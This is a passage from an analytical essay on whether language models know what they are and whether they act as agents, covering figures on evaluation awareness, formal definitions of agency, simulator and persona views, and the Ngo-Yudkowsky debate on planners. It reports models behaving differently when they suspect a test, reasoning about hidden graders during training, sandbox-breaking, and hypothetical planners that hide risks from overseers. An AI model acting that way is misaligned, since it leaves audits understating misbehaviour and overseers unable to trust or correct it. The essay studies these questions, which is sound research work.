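Most of the figures for newer models are counts. According to the LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 remarked on being tested in 10 to 15% of Anthropic's behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models. Apollo found so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it didn't expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic reported a significant further rise for Claude Sonnet 5.

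Counting a model's remarks about being tested can overstate or understate its awareness of tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports about 30% more such remarks than for Opus 4.6. Anthropic traced the increase mainly to more refusals and to a change in how the model phrased them, and much less to any change in how it reasoned about tests. But when Anthropic's researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found signs that it was considering the possibility of a test in about 29% of transcripts, whether or not it said so.

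The newest figures are for Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November 2026 according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected it was being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic thinks this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

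*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the LessWrong user cheema (2026), discusses measurements of evaluation awareness based on models' internal activity. An investigator with access to this activity reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the model internally treated the situation as a test and this had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36%, Mythos 5.1 in 35% and Opus 5 in 32%.

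If these scores are right, they reflect whether a model uses self-knowledge as well as whether it has it. But cheema objects that Anthropic's wording leaves the true frequency unclear, and that the company hardly estimates the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. The second objection is more serious. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of the transcripts in which it suspects nothing and in 1% of those in which it suspects a test, and only the suspicion causes the difference. If it suspects a test in 43% of transcripts, the audit will find misbehaviour in about 2.7%. In real use, where nothing arouses suspicion, the rate would be 4%, so the audit would understate it by about a third. If suspicion had no effect on behaviour, the audit would be accurate at any level of awareness. Readers can't tell from the 43% which of these is the case.

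The 1 to 3% for the earlier models and the 43% for Mythos 5.2 also shouldn't be read as a trend, because the first figure is based on remarks and the second on judgments about internal activity. The four figures from the same audit are easier to compare, and they show a moderate rise. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more widespread than the company believes.

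### Wrong names and false alarms

The same models also make mistakes that suggest they don't fully understand what they are. Finished assistants have identified themselves as another company's model, as Gemini-Pro did in Chinese. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, the model sometimes inferred correctly that it was being tested but attributed the test to other organisations, such as Redwood Research. OpenAI found that the model used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, and that the name came up more often than "OpenAI" across five tests. The word may have become a general term for testers. If so, the model was less confused than it seemed, but its chain of thought was also a less reliable record of what it believed.

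A model getting its own name wrong is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it seems. A temp worker may not know which subsidiary pays her but still know exactly what her supervisor checks. A model's name is also one of the few facts about itself that it hardly ever needs in the rest of its training, while the tendencies of whatever scores its work matter on every task.

The false alarms are a bigger problem for Cotra's side. OpenAI's researchers searched samples of real use for metagaming and confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations with the company's coding tool and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's replies. The model showed no awareness in any of these cases that it was in real use. These errors are rare, but they are about something a model must know to be situationally aware.

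Some false alarms are unavoidable, even for a model that reasons well. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 conversations are tests. A model about as good at spotting tests as Gemini 2.5 Pro was in 2025 might flag half the tests and a tenth of the real conversations. It would flag 25 tests and 95 real conversations, so about four in five of its alarms would be false. Most of the alarms raised by a person with the same clues would also be false. Inconsistency, rather than false alarms, counts against a stable self-concept, and OpenAI found a good deal of it. Models used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably and switched between them within one chain of thought. By the end of the training run, the researchers often couldn't say whether the model thought it was in a test.

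This looks like a strong and general expectation that something will score the answer, with only a vague idea of who will score it and when. It looks less like a clear knowledge of its situation that the model is hiding. Cotra's Alex had a much clearer idea of its scorers, but the expectation alone is enough for the simplest part of her story, in which the model adjusts its work to suit the scorer. It also goes well beyond the recited facts that Ricón saw in GPT-4.

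### Ngo's forecast

In 2023, Richard Ngo, the first author of *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, predicted that models would have human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025. According to Ricón's post on Nintil, this included understanding that they are neural networks and how their actions connect with the world. Ricón offered to bet against the prediction and to work out precise terms, but his post doesn't set any, and the outcome of a bet would depend on them.

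Ngo won the bet if it was on his explanation of the phrase. By the end of 2025, the leading assistants could explain what they were and could often follow an instruction addressed to AIs. Without cues in the prompt, o3 reasoned about hidden tests, who might read its records and what would earn reward, and this reasoning changed its behavior. All of these models had undergone extensive fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so we can't conclude anything about text prediction alone from his success.

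The "human-level" part of the forecast is harder to defend. Claude 3 Opus scored far below people on some tasks of the Situational Awareness Dataset, and in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was still worse than people at telling tests from real use. Models have also given a rival firm's name as their own and lost track, partway through their reasoning, of whether they were in training or deployed, which are mistakes adults don't normally make. Models did know far more about how developers build neural networks than most people know about how brains develop, but the forecast, as Ricón reports it, includes no method for weighing these strengths against the weaknesses.

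A fair referee would probably have sided with Ngo on everything except the word "human-level", and called that part undecided. Ricón's reason for betting, that training at the time did not push models towards self-knowledge, held up less well. The analysis of o3's training that followed in March 2026 makes that claim very hard to maintain for reinforcement learning on scored tasks.

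## Does an accurate model of the world make a system an agent?

In Cotra's story, Alex must know what it is and also choose its outputs for the effects they will have. Some people expect a sufficiently good model of the world to bring agency with it, while others see the two as separate. To decide between these views, we need a way to tell agents from other systems that doesn't depend on how clever they seem.

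### Would it act differently if its actions did something else?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy, the rule that gives its action in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent, because it would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

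The main example in "Discovering Agents" is a mouse on ice in the middle of three squares. The mouse ends up where it was heading 75% of the time and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and heading left gets it 30% of the time. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, heading left becomes the 70% option. A mouse that switches to heading left, given enough trials to notice the change, is an agent by the paper's definition. The experimenters can also test what the mouse is after by making the cheese equally likely wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

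A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on in a cold room and make the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually can't adapt, because its weights no longer change.

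A language model can be an exception, since it can adapt to what it reads even though its weights are frozen. Suppose an assistant must free disk space, and its prompt says that the delete command now only moves files to an archive on the same disk. A capable assistant will look for another command. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because one can tell them what their actions will do, and an assistant can be tested the same way.

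### How much does a goal help to predict behaviour?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two ways of predicting a system's choices. One assumes that the system pursues a certain goal with some level of skill and is otherwise random. The other assumes that it chooses completely at random among its *k* options. For a single choice,

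MEG = average of [log *p*(choice, given the goal) − log(1/*k*)]

with the level of skill set to whatever predicts best. If a mouse can go left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the first prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 and the second −0.69. The mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because the cheese predicts its behaviour equally well, although MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

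By the same calculation, a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly scores 0.69 per decision for the goal of a comfortable room. It would still score 0.69 if someone swapped the heater for a cooler, because it would then reliably make the room less comfortable. MEG therefore gives the thermostat the maximum score even though it fails the causal test. The score measures how well a goal summarises what a system does, while the causal test checks whether the system would act differently if its actions had different consequences. Cotra's argument requires a system that would, because Alex has to change tactics when its circumstances change.

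MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal its outputs can't affect. A weather model's forecasts don't change the weather, so the model scores zero for the goal of causing rain or sunshine. But its forecasts do affect its accuracy, so an accurate model scores high for the goal of accuracy. Its training process also passes the causal test for accuracy, because a different scoring rule would have produced different forecasts. In this thin sense every trained predictor has something like a goal, but the goal concerns only the score, and nobody fears that a weather model will change the weather to make its forecasts come true.

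During pretraining, a language model is in the same position as the weather model, because its predictions can't change the training text. When people use it, its outputs reach readers and sometimes tools, so it could score above zero for goals about the world. Whether it does depends on how it chooses those outputs.

### What a competent agent has to know

The implication from agent to world model is much easier to defend than the one from world model to agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a version of it for simple environments. They assume that

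- the environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent has at least two actions and sees the whole state;
- the probability *P* that an action taken in one state leads to another never changes;
- the agent always makes the same choice when it has the same history and goal.

In this setting, a world model is an estimate of all these probabilities. The agent receives goals of up to *n* steps, which can include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. For every goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed 50% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

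Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can give such an agent goals and observe its choices can work out every probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

When *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.2, the error is at most 0.08 for goals of up to 101 steps and 0.025 for goals of up to 1,001 steps. So an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model. But the model may contain very little information about rare events. If *P* is 0.001 and *n* is 101, the error can reach 0.005, five times the probability itself.

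In the proof, the agent faces something like a bet. For example, a robot has a sticky drawer that opens with some unknown probability. The robot meets its goal if it presses a red button and the drawer then opens at most *r* times in ten attempts, or if it presses a blue button and the drawer then opens more than *r* times. A perfect robot will press the button that gives it the better chance. The experimenters repeat this for different values of *r*. If the robot presses blue for every *r* up to 6 and red from 7 onwards, they can infer, without looking inside the robot, that the drawer opens between about 65% and 74% of the time. Using more than ten attempts would narrow the range.

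Richens and colleagues also tried the method on trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. For the random agents, *δ* must be below one half and the recovered model is less accurate.

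The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but Richens and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needn't contain a world model. For example, an agent choosing between two levers for an immediate prize only needs to know which lever yields the prize more often, not how often either does.

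The theorem also doesn't imply self-knowledge, because the agent only has to model the states in its environment. If none of those states involves the computer the agent runs on, the agent can meet all the theorem's conditions without containing any information about that computer.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The theorem doesn't work in reverse, because a world model leaves open what to do. Richens and colleagues explain this by comparing their result with two older kinds of problem. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a world model and a policy. Their own method recovers the world model from a policy and its goals. A world model alone doesn't determine a policy or a goal, and Richens and colleagues note that an accurate one can help with any well-defined objective.

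But it takes very little to add the missing goal. Given a predictor that can estimate what each action would lead to, a programmer only has to write this loop:

1. List the available actions.
2. For each action, ask the predictor for the probability of each outcome.
3. Multiply each probability by the value of that outcome, and add up the results.
4. Take the action with the highest total, observe what happens, and start again.

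In symbols, the loop picks the action *a* that maximizes Σ *P*(*o* | *s*, *a*) × *V*(*o*), where *s* is the current state, *o* runs over the possible outcomes and *V*(*o*) is the value the programmer gives each outcome.

Suppose the loop controls a reservoir before a storm, and the programmer has assigned a value of −100 to a flood, −20 to a summer water shortage and 0 to any other outcome. All the numbers are invented.

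| Action | Probability of a flood | Probability of a shortage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the gates shut | 30% | 5% | −31 |
| Open them halfway | 8% | 20% | −12 |
| Open them fully | 2% | 70% | −16 |

The loop opens the gates halfway. If the programmer changes the value of a shortage to −10, the totals become −30.5, −10 and −9, and the loop opens them fully. If a saboteur values a flood at +100 and a shortage at 0, the totals become 30, 8 and 2, and the gates stay shut. The predictor is the same in all three cases, and only one line of values changes.

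The loop also passes the causal test. Suppose the values are the original ones, but the gates jam so that the command to open them halfway leaves them shut. Once the predictor has this information, that command's total falls to −31, and the loop opens the gates fully.

However, the loop needs a predictor that can estimate what would happen if someone took an action, and a predictor trained on records may learn only which events usually occur together. Operators mostly open the gates when a bad storm is coming, so in the records open gates often accompany floods. A predictor that had learned only this pattern might give a 40% chance of a flood after either way of opening the gates. The totals would then be −31, −44 and −54, and the loop would keep the gates shut in a storm. This predictor could predict the next line of the logbook very accurately and still be useless for running the reservoir.

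### A perfect GPT

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the gap between predictor and agent look even smaller. While discussing a debate between Ngo and the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky about whether planning systems are dangerous, he imagines GPT-∞, which is identical to GPT-3 except that it is infinitely good at predicting text. Given the opening of a paper that solves the problem of making AI safe, it writes the rest. This looks harmless because GPT-∞ only predicts text, but someone could also describe the current state of the world and ask it to continue a list of a malevolent superintelligence's actions. If it predicts every action correctly, it must contain an accurate model of such an agent. Alexander says that to become that agent, it only has to "connect that model to its output device".

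Alexander calls his own assumptions silly, and his argument depends heavily on them. GPT-3 was trained to predict the kind of text found in its corpus. Most texts that claim to solve a famous problem are wrong, and people wrote all the existing stories about superintelligent villains. A perfect predictor of such text would produce a convincing but mistaken paper, and a villain about as clever as a novelist could make him. To get a correct paper or a truly superintelligent villain, one has to assume that GPT-∞ predicts what is true, or what a superintelligence would really do. Ordinary pretraining doesn't directly reward that.

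The thought experiment still supports the weaker claim that a predictor that can describe an agent's choices in detail has most of what it needs to make them, and that somebody can supply the rest by passing its outputs to tools. Alexander grants that this is less worrying than many scenarios, because GPT-∞ isn't trying to make that connection itself. He thinks Yudkowsky's fear is that training might make the connection by accident, if a malevolent agent would get more reward than a well-behaved tool. This can't easily happen in pretraining, where scheming brings no reward, but the fear is more reasonable for reinforcement learning.

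### Actors and their characters

If a language model can write an agent's part without being that agent, it may be wrong to ask what the model itself wants. Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, developed this idea in Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022). Janus observed that GPT doesn't seem to pursue any overall goal, but that a suitable prompt can make it behave as if it had one. Janus proposed calling the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Similarly, the laws of physics govern how both people and rocks change from one moment to the next, but the laws don't have a person's aims. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, researchers in the 2010s had debated which kind of AI would be safest, and Janus thought GPT was none of the kinds they had considered.

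Even if the simulator view is right, a model can still be unsafe. In *Simulators vs Agents*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, WillPetillo (2025) argues that simulated goals may drive behaviour even if the base model has no goals. A model might behave well only because it is simulating someone who behaves well, and it might also simulate someone who deceives people. WillPetillo expects real systems to be mixtures of tool, agent and simulator, in proportions that depend on their training.

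Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply a similar idea to finished assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, people who talk to an assistant are talking to something like a character in a story. A forum version of the essay, also called *The persona selection model*, compares language models to actors or authors. Anthropic's short summary, *Persona selection model*, describes the Assistant before later training as pure role-play and holds that the basic picture remains true afterwards.

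On this view, the Assistant has the goals and the model plays the Assistant. For many practical purposes, this distinction doesn't matter. Suppose an assistant is booking a train ticket, the booking page rejects the card, and it successfully pays another way. The traveller gets the ticket whether the assistant was trying to get it or predicting what a diligent assistant would do next. The assistant also passes the causal test in both cases, because it chose that output for its effect.

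Whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character in the text makes a difference when the character is unlikely to succeed. If a base model reads the record of a chess game between two beginners, the best prediction of the next move is often a poor move, even if the model could find a better one. The beginner wants to win, but the model doesn't use all its ability to help her. A system whose own goal was to win would play as well as it could. So a character's goals affect a base model's outputs only as far as the text makes that plausible.

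Reinforcement learning removes this limit, because it rewards winning moves however implausible they are for the character. This is a problem for the persona account. OpenAI's o3, for example, reasoned more and more about hidden graders during reinforcement learning, which isn't an obvious trait of any helpful character in its pretraining text. Marks and colleagues could answer that training had refined the Assistant into a character who worries about graders. But if the Assistant can acquire any trait that gets rewarded, attributing a goal to the character rather than the model no longer tells us much about what the system will do.

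### When outputs change what happens next

A text predictor in pretraining can't affect its own score by changing the world, but a widely read system that publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank might be able to. Suppose that if it publishes 99%, depositors panic and a run follows 99% of the time, and if it publishes 10%, most of them stay calm and a run follows 10% of the time. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to publish.

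The forecast that causes panic scores better, however. With the usual loss for predictions, its average is about 0.06, compared with 0.33 for the calm one, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. If the developers repeatedly publish forecasts, wait for the result and reinforce whatever scored well, they will select forecasts for their effects and push the system towards causing runs. Training it on the same task using only records of the past won't do this, because its predictions can't change those records.

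Language models are part of a slower loop of this kind. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* gives the example of a model that finds a good way to explain a formula. People learn the explanation from it and repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model trains on those texts. If the next model comes up with the same explanation, training will reinforce it. According to the post, none of this requires the model to want anything. The effect is probably weak, because each model has only a small influence on the next model's training data, and the reinforcement goes to a different model.

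Recommender systems are a more immediate case. They can get more clicks by changing what people like. To prevent this, an earlier proposal was to reward them for the clicks that a model of the user predicts instead of for real ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that if engineers build the user model from records of how people reacted to past recommendations, its predictions already reflect how recommendations change people's opinions. The recommender's policy would then adapt to those changes, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that it would be influencing people in a goal-directed way, even though it never gets a reward for a real click.

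Reinforcement learning selects outputs by their results. Suppose that, in a corpus of advice about a broken printer, 70% of the answers suggest restarting it, which works 10% of the time; 25% suggest a new driver, which works 40% of the time; and 5% suggest a new cable, which works 90% of the time. A model that has learned to predict the corpus will give the three answers in the same proportions and solve 21.5% of the problems. Reinforcement learning that rewards a working printer will push the model towards suggesting a new cable, and its success rate towards 90%. If the manufacturer then changes the printer so that a new cable never helps, further reinforcement learning will move the model towards suggesting a new driver, whereas more training on the old corpus will leave the predictive model's proportions unchanged.

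So, of the two training processes, reinforcement learning passes the causal test and pretraining fails it, at least for goals about printers. The finished model is harder to classify. It may have learned only that "cable" is the right thing to say. If so, it resembles the thermostat, and its goal-directedness lies in its training. Or it may have learned to work out which advice will succeed, and then it will change its answer as soon as it reads about the new printer. Training on many different tasks favours the second outcome, because no fixed list of answers will cover them all.

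### What the measurements show

Tests of real models have found goal-directed behaviour, but it isn't very consistent. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) was led by Tom Everitt, who also worked on the causal definition, the MEG score and the theorem. It defines goal-directedness as how fully a model uses the abilities it has to pursue a given goal, so failing a task through lack of ability doesn't count against the model. For example, a model may be able to estimate a block's height well by measuring it several times. If it measures each block only once when asked to build the tallest possible tower, it may choose the wrong blocks despite being able to choose the right ones. The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four main tasks that require several abilities at once, and found that most weren't fully goal-directed.

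*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines one language model agent in more detail. The researchers altered its environment in controlled ways and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent performed well when the changes left the task equally hard, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another, as one would expect if it were pursuing a goal and not just repeating a memorised route. But its behaviour was also affected by things that resembled a goal and were irrelevant to the task, which a system that reliably pursues its goal should ignore. The researchers also looked for information about the goal in the agent's internal activity, because behaviour alone can't always show whether an agent fails because it lacks ability or because it isn't pursuing the goal.

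These results fit neither a pure predictor nor Cotra's Alex. The 2025 figures come from models trained with less reinforcement learning on long tasks than the leading models of 2026, so they may understate how goal-directed today's systems are.

### Constantin's list

In April 2023 the writer Sarah Constantin argued in "Why I Am Not An AI Doomer" that machine-learning models of the time lacked what an agent needs. According to the forum post *[Link] Sarah Constantin*, she questioned whether the main lines of research would give AI adequate world models, an ability to infer causes, and goals that survive a change in how the system understands the world. She therefore expected AI with general intelligence and agency to be more than ten years away. A commenter under *[Link] Sarah Constantin* objected that ChatGPT already behaved a bit like an agent when asked to plan.

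Of her doubts, the one about world models now looks weakest, though people still disagree about what the term means. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use it for video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of system. If a world model is whatever lets a system predict the results of its actions, the theorem implies that any agent able to pursue a wide range of goals that take many steps, in an environment of the right kind, has one. Some systems now complete long tasks with tools, which is at least some evidence that training can produce such models.

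Her point about causes is a good one, as the reservoir logbook illustrates, but it applies best to models that only read. A model that acts during reinforcement learning and sees the results gets direct evidence of what its actions cause. Even so, Richens and colleagues show that an agent could handle every goal in a familiar environment without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. It would need that knowledge if the environment changed.

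The stability of goals is still the least settled item on her list. For example, a system built to protect a species of frog might learn that biologists have divided the species in two, and it would then have to decide what its goal means. Neither of the two studies of goal-directedness establishes whether models could do this reliably, but an agent that can be distracted by irrelevant cues is unlikely to be very good at it.

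In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin wrote that she no longer stood by her 2023 post and expected the industry to build real minds sooner or later. She still thought the models of the time lacked agency, which she suspected might include awareness of one's own existence. She thought an AI would need this before it could reliably protect itself or gather resources.

The reservoir loop suggests that self-protection may need less than that. Suppose its predictor includes the facts that the control computer is in a basement by the river and that the gates will jam if the computer gets wet. The loop will then favour actions that keep the basement dry, because a jammed gate makes a flood more likely. It would protect the computer as it would a pump, without representing the computer as itself.

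## Could a system do general science and engineering without being an agent?

In 2022, Ricón said he could imagine a system that did general science and engineering with no agency and no concept of itself. A year later he described such a system in more detail. A user asks an assistant called Chad for the cheapest possible rocket that can carry a small mass to orbit. Chad answers with rough calculations, former SpaceX engineers to contact, possible sites for a factory, and investors who might pay for it. Its plan includes building and testing prototypes, because nobody can design a rocket engine by thought alone. The user holds the meetings, sends Chad the test data and gets more ideas. When the rocket eventually works, Chad waits for the next request.

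By then, however, Ricón was calling this system an agent, though Chad lacks a drive to optimise without limit. He illustrates that drive with a machine that makes a cup of tea, then makes another in case something was wrong with the first, and ends up mining asteroids for clay. Suppose Chad estimates that the rocket has a 97% chance of reaching orbit. It has finished if its task is to get that chance above 95%, but if its task is to make the chance as high as possible, it can always do more, such as building a spare rocket or putting guards around the launch site.

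The change drops part of the 2022 claim. Chad revises its plan when an engine fails a test, so it chooses its outputs for their effects and would choose differently if they had different effects. That makes it an agent in the narrower sense, even though the user does all the physical work. Ricón still held that such a system could stop when the job was done and needed no self-concept. The story is an odd illustration of the point about self-concept, because Chad begins by saying it is a large language model trained by OpenAI. Ricón would presumably call that recitation, and nothing later in the story requires Chad to do more than recite facts about itself.

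Ricón acknowledges that it is weaker to show that such a system is possible than to show that it is likely. If even Chad is an agent, it remains unclear whether Ricón's original system, which has no agency, could do the same work.

### Leaving the decisions to people

Some older proposals separate planning from acting more sharply. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described "tool AI", which would work out which action best serves some purpose, show the user the result, and let the user decide, much as a map program suggests a route but doesn't drive the car. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, suggested that general ability could come from many separate services. One service might propose designs while another looked for faults in them, and neither would need a long-term goal.

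Carlsmith suggests in *Scheming AIs* that coding and some kinds of research may not require self-knowledge. To find a bug in payroll software, for example, a system has to understand payrolls and software, but it doesn't obviously have to understand what kind of system it is.

Richard Ngo defended a similar view in September 2021, in the debate with Yudkowsky that later prompted Scott Alexander's thought experiment about GPT-∞. They discussed whether an AI could be much better than people at understanding the world but less agentic. Ngo expected that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals. He argued that evolution shaped people to survive and compete but did very little to make them good at science, so an AI with Einstein's ability at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

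Ngo also found it plausible that an agent could solve scientific problems with very little awareness of being an AI in training. He thought an AI was unlikely to develop a model of itself by chance, without strong pressure from training. Ricón wrote something similar a year later. Ngo nevertheless went on to predict human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025. His prediction is compatible with that view if training does apply such pressure, as reinforcement learning on scored tasks seems to.

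Ngo thought an AI scientist might also lack coherence over long periods. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might be very good at finding patterns in the data, but fail to stay on task when left to run for a month. Yudkowsky answered that AIs can unexpectedly exceed such limits. He recalled a language model that had trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then handled about 4,000. A simpler problem is that the limit lasts only while developers have no reason to train AIs on longer tasks, and the leading developers now have plenty of reason to do so.

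### A planner for imaginary problems

Later in the debate, Ngo described a system that takes a situation and a goal and returns a plan for getting from one to the other. If someone describes a situation that isn't real, the system returns a plan that would work there, but it isn't trying to achieve anything in its actual situation.

Suppose a system has to write instructions for heating a powder to 400 °C, and the technician who will follow them always sets the furnace 50 degrees too high. An agent that knew this and wanted the powder at 400 °C would write "350". Ngo's planner has only a description of the furnace and the powder, and its output doesn't depend on what that output will cause, so it writes "400" and the powder overheats.

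If someone adds the technician's habit to the description, the planner writes "350" because that instruction works in the situation described. Nothing inside the planner has changed. If the description also mentions a director who will cancel the project if she hears about a certain risk, the plan most likely to succeed may be one that hides the risk from her.

Yudkowsky made this point more generally. He accepted that Ngo's description was coherent and that such a planner might be noticeably less dangerous than an ordinary agent. But he argued that anyone could give it the real world as its imaginary situation, and it would then produce the same dangerous plans without acquiring any new desire. He thought the danger came from "the structure of planning", not from caring about reality. He also doubted that training on imaginary problems would reliably produce a system concerned only with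 imaginary problems.

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, pointed out that the planner still only describes plans, whereas an agent carries them out. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought a single command in the surrounding software could remove this difference. Ngo asked whether training could produce a planner that spent 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that a designer of nanotechnology that spent 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators would be lethal.

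Ngo's other suggestion was to let the planner output only a short, general plan. Yudkowsky answered that a program that prints "go save the world" is safe only because it does no useful work. A system has to search through many complicated possibilities to find a plan that people couldn't have found themselves, and he thought the danger came from that search. The forum post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* applies the same reasoning to an oracle that only writes down plans that would work.

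These arguments are more about safety than about agency. If Yudkowsky is right, a system could plan an engineering project without being an agent, and people would still have reason to fear its plans. How much they should fear them depends on what the system searches through. A search through every way of getting a factory built includes ways of deceiving the director, which wouldn't come up in a search through crystal structures for one that binds carbon dioxide.

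Yudkowsky allowed for something like this in mathematics, where he thought a fairly shallow system with a huge memory and a deep search might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach, though he wasn't sure. He considered science harder because the system must form hypotheses about the real world and often devise experiments, which means choosing actions for what they will reveal. He thought an AI that only interpreted observations it had no part in producing would be more dangerous than one that did pure mathematics, but perhaps less dangerous than one that did active science.

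Yudkowsky also warned that a system that learns one skill may gain others with it. A system that learns to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones, whether or not its developers want that, and he suspected that designing advanced technology and manipulating people have more in common than they seem to. Ngo replied that people had already built systems that beat humans at quite a few tasks without being general enough even to try to take over the world. Yudkowsky agreed completely, but they differed over how far that could continue. Neither had a way to measure how much two skills overlap before somebody trains a system on one of them.

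### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Gillen and Barnett (2024), in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, argue more directly that hard science requires goal-directed behaviour. They have in mind an AI that does the equivalent of years of human work, on the scale of curing cancer or the Manhattan Project. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows in advance which steps will lead to a cure, so people can specify the task only by its outcome.
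2. The work will run into many obstacles that differ from each other and from anything in the AI's training.
3. The AI can't have memorised a way around each of them, so it has to work out new strategies as it goes.
4. What makes a new strategy a good one is that it still leads to the outcome, so the AI must be able to recognise which actions lead there.
5. Its behaviour will therefore look like that of a system that takes actions to achieve an outcome.

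They call such behaviour approximately consequentialist, and they define a consequentialist goal by what success depends on. If *G* stands for success, *S* for the state of the world at the end and *A* for the earlier actions, then

P(*G* | *S*, *A*) = P(*G* | *S*)

Whether a system achieves a goal of this kind depends only on the final state, however the system got there. "Methanol is flowing from the plant in 2030" is such a goal. "Never lie to the inspectors" isn't, because two histories that end with the same working plant can differ in whether somebody lied. Gillen and Barnett recognise that people have many constraints like the one on lying. They don't claim that building an AI with the right constraints is impossible, but they think it is unlikely with current methods.

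Steps 2 to 4 are persuasive for the project as a whole. But a project can pursue an outcome even if most of its parts don't. Many people did useful work for the Manhattan Project without knowing that it was building a bomb, because somebody else decided what they should work on next. An AI could fill a similar role while people dealt with the obstacles. This reply gets weaker as people delegate more, and it fails completely if the AI works alone for years, which is the case Gillen and Barnett assume.

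Ricón would reply with the example of Chad, which gets around obstacles until the rocket works and then stops. Gillen and Barnett would ask how the developers know they have trained such a system. An AI whose goal is working rockets and an AI whose goal is satisfied customers will behave alike as long as the rockets work, and training based only on behaviour can't distinguish them. This is a good reason to doubt that Chad would be easy to build, but not a reason to think that engineering requires a system that never stops.

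### Designing a catalyst

Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that agents would outperform tools even at purely intellectual work. A system that can decide which data to look at, which calculation to run and which experiment to try will learn faster than one that waits for instructions, and each of these decisions is a choice of action. He also expected companies to prefer agents, because having a person approve every step slows the work down.

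We can test all these arguments on one invented project. Suppose a company wants a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methanol at a low temperature.

| Step | What someone has to choose | Who could choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the target | Whether yield, price or lifetime matters most | The company |
| Predict how well 200,000 known materials would work | Nothing | Nobody needs to |
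| Simulate some of them in detail | Which ones are worth the computing time | A search program |
| Make and test a few | Which tests would reveal most | Chemists, or a program that ranks tests |
| Respond when the best catalyst dies after 40 hours | Whether to repair it, replace it or relax the target | Someone who knows what the project is for |
| Build a pilot plant | Whom to hire, pay and persuade | The company, or an assistant like Chad |

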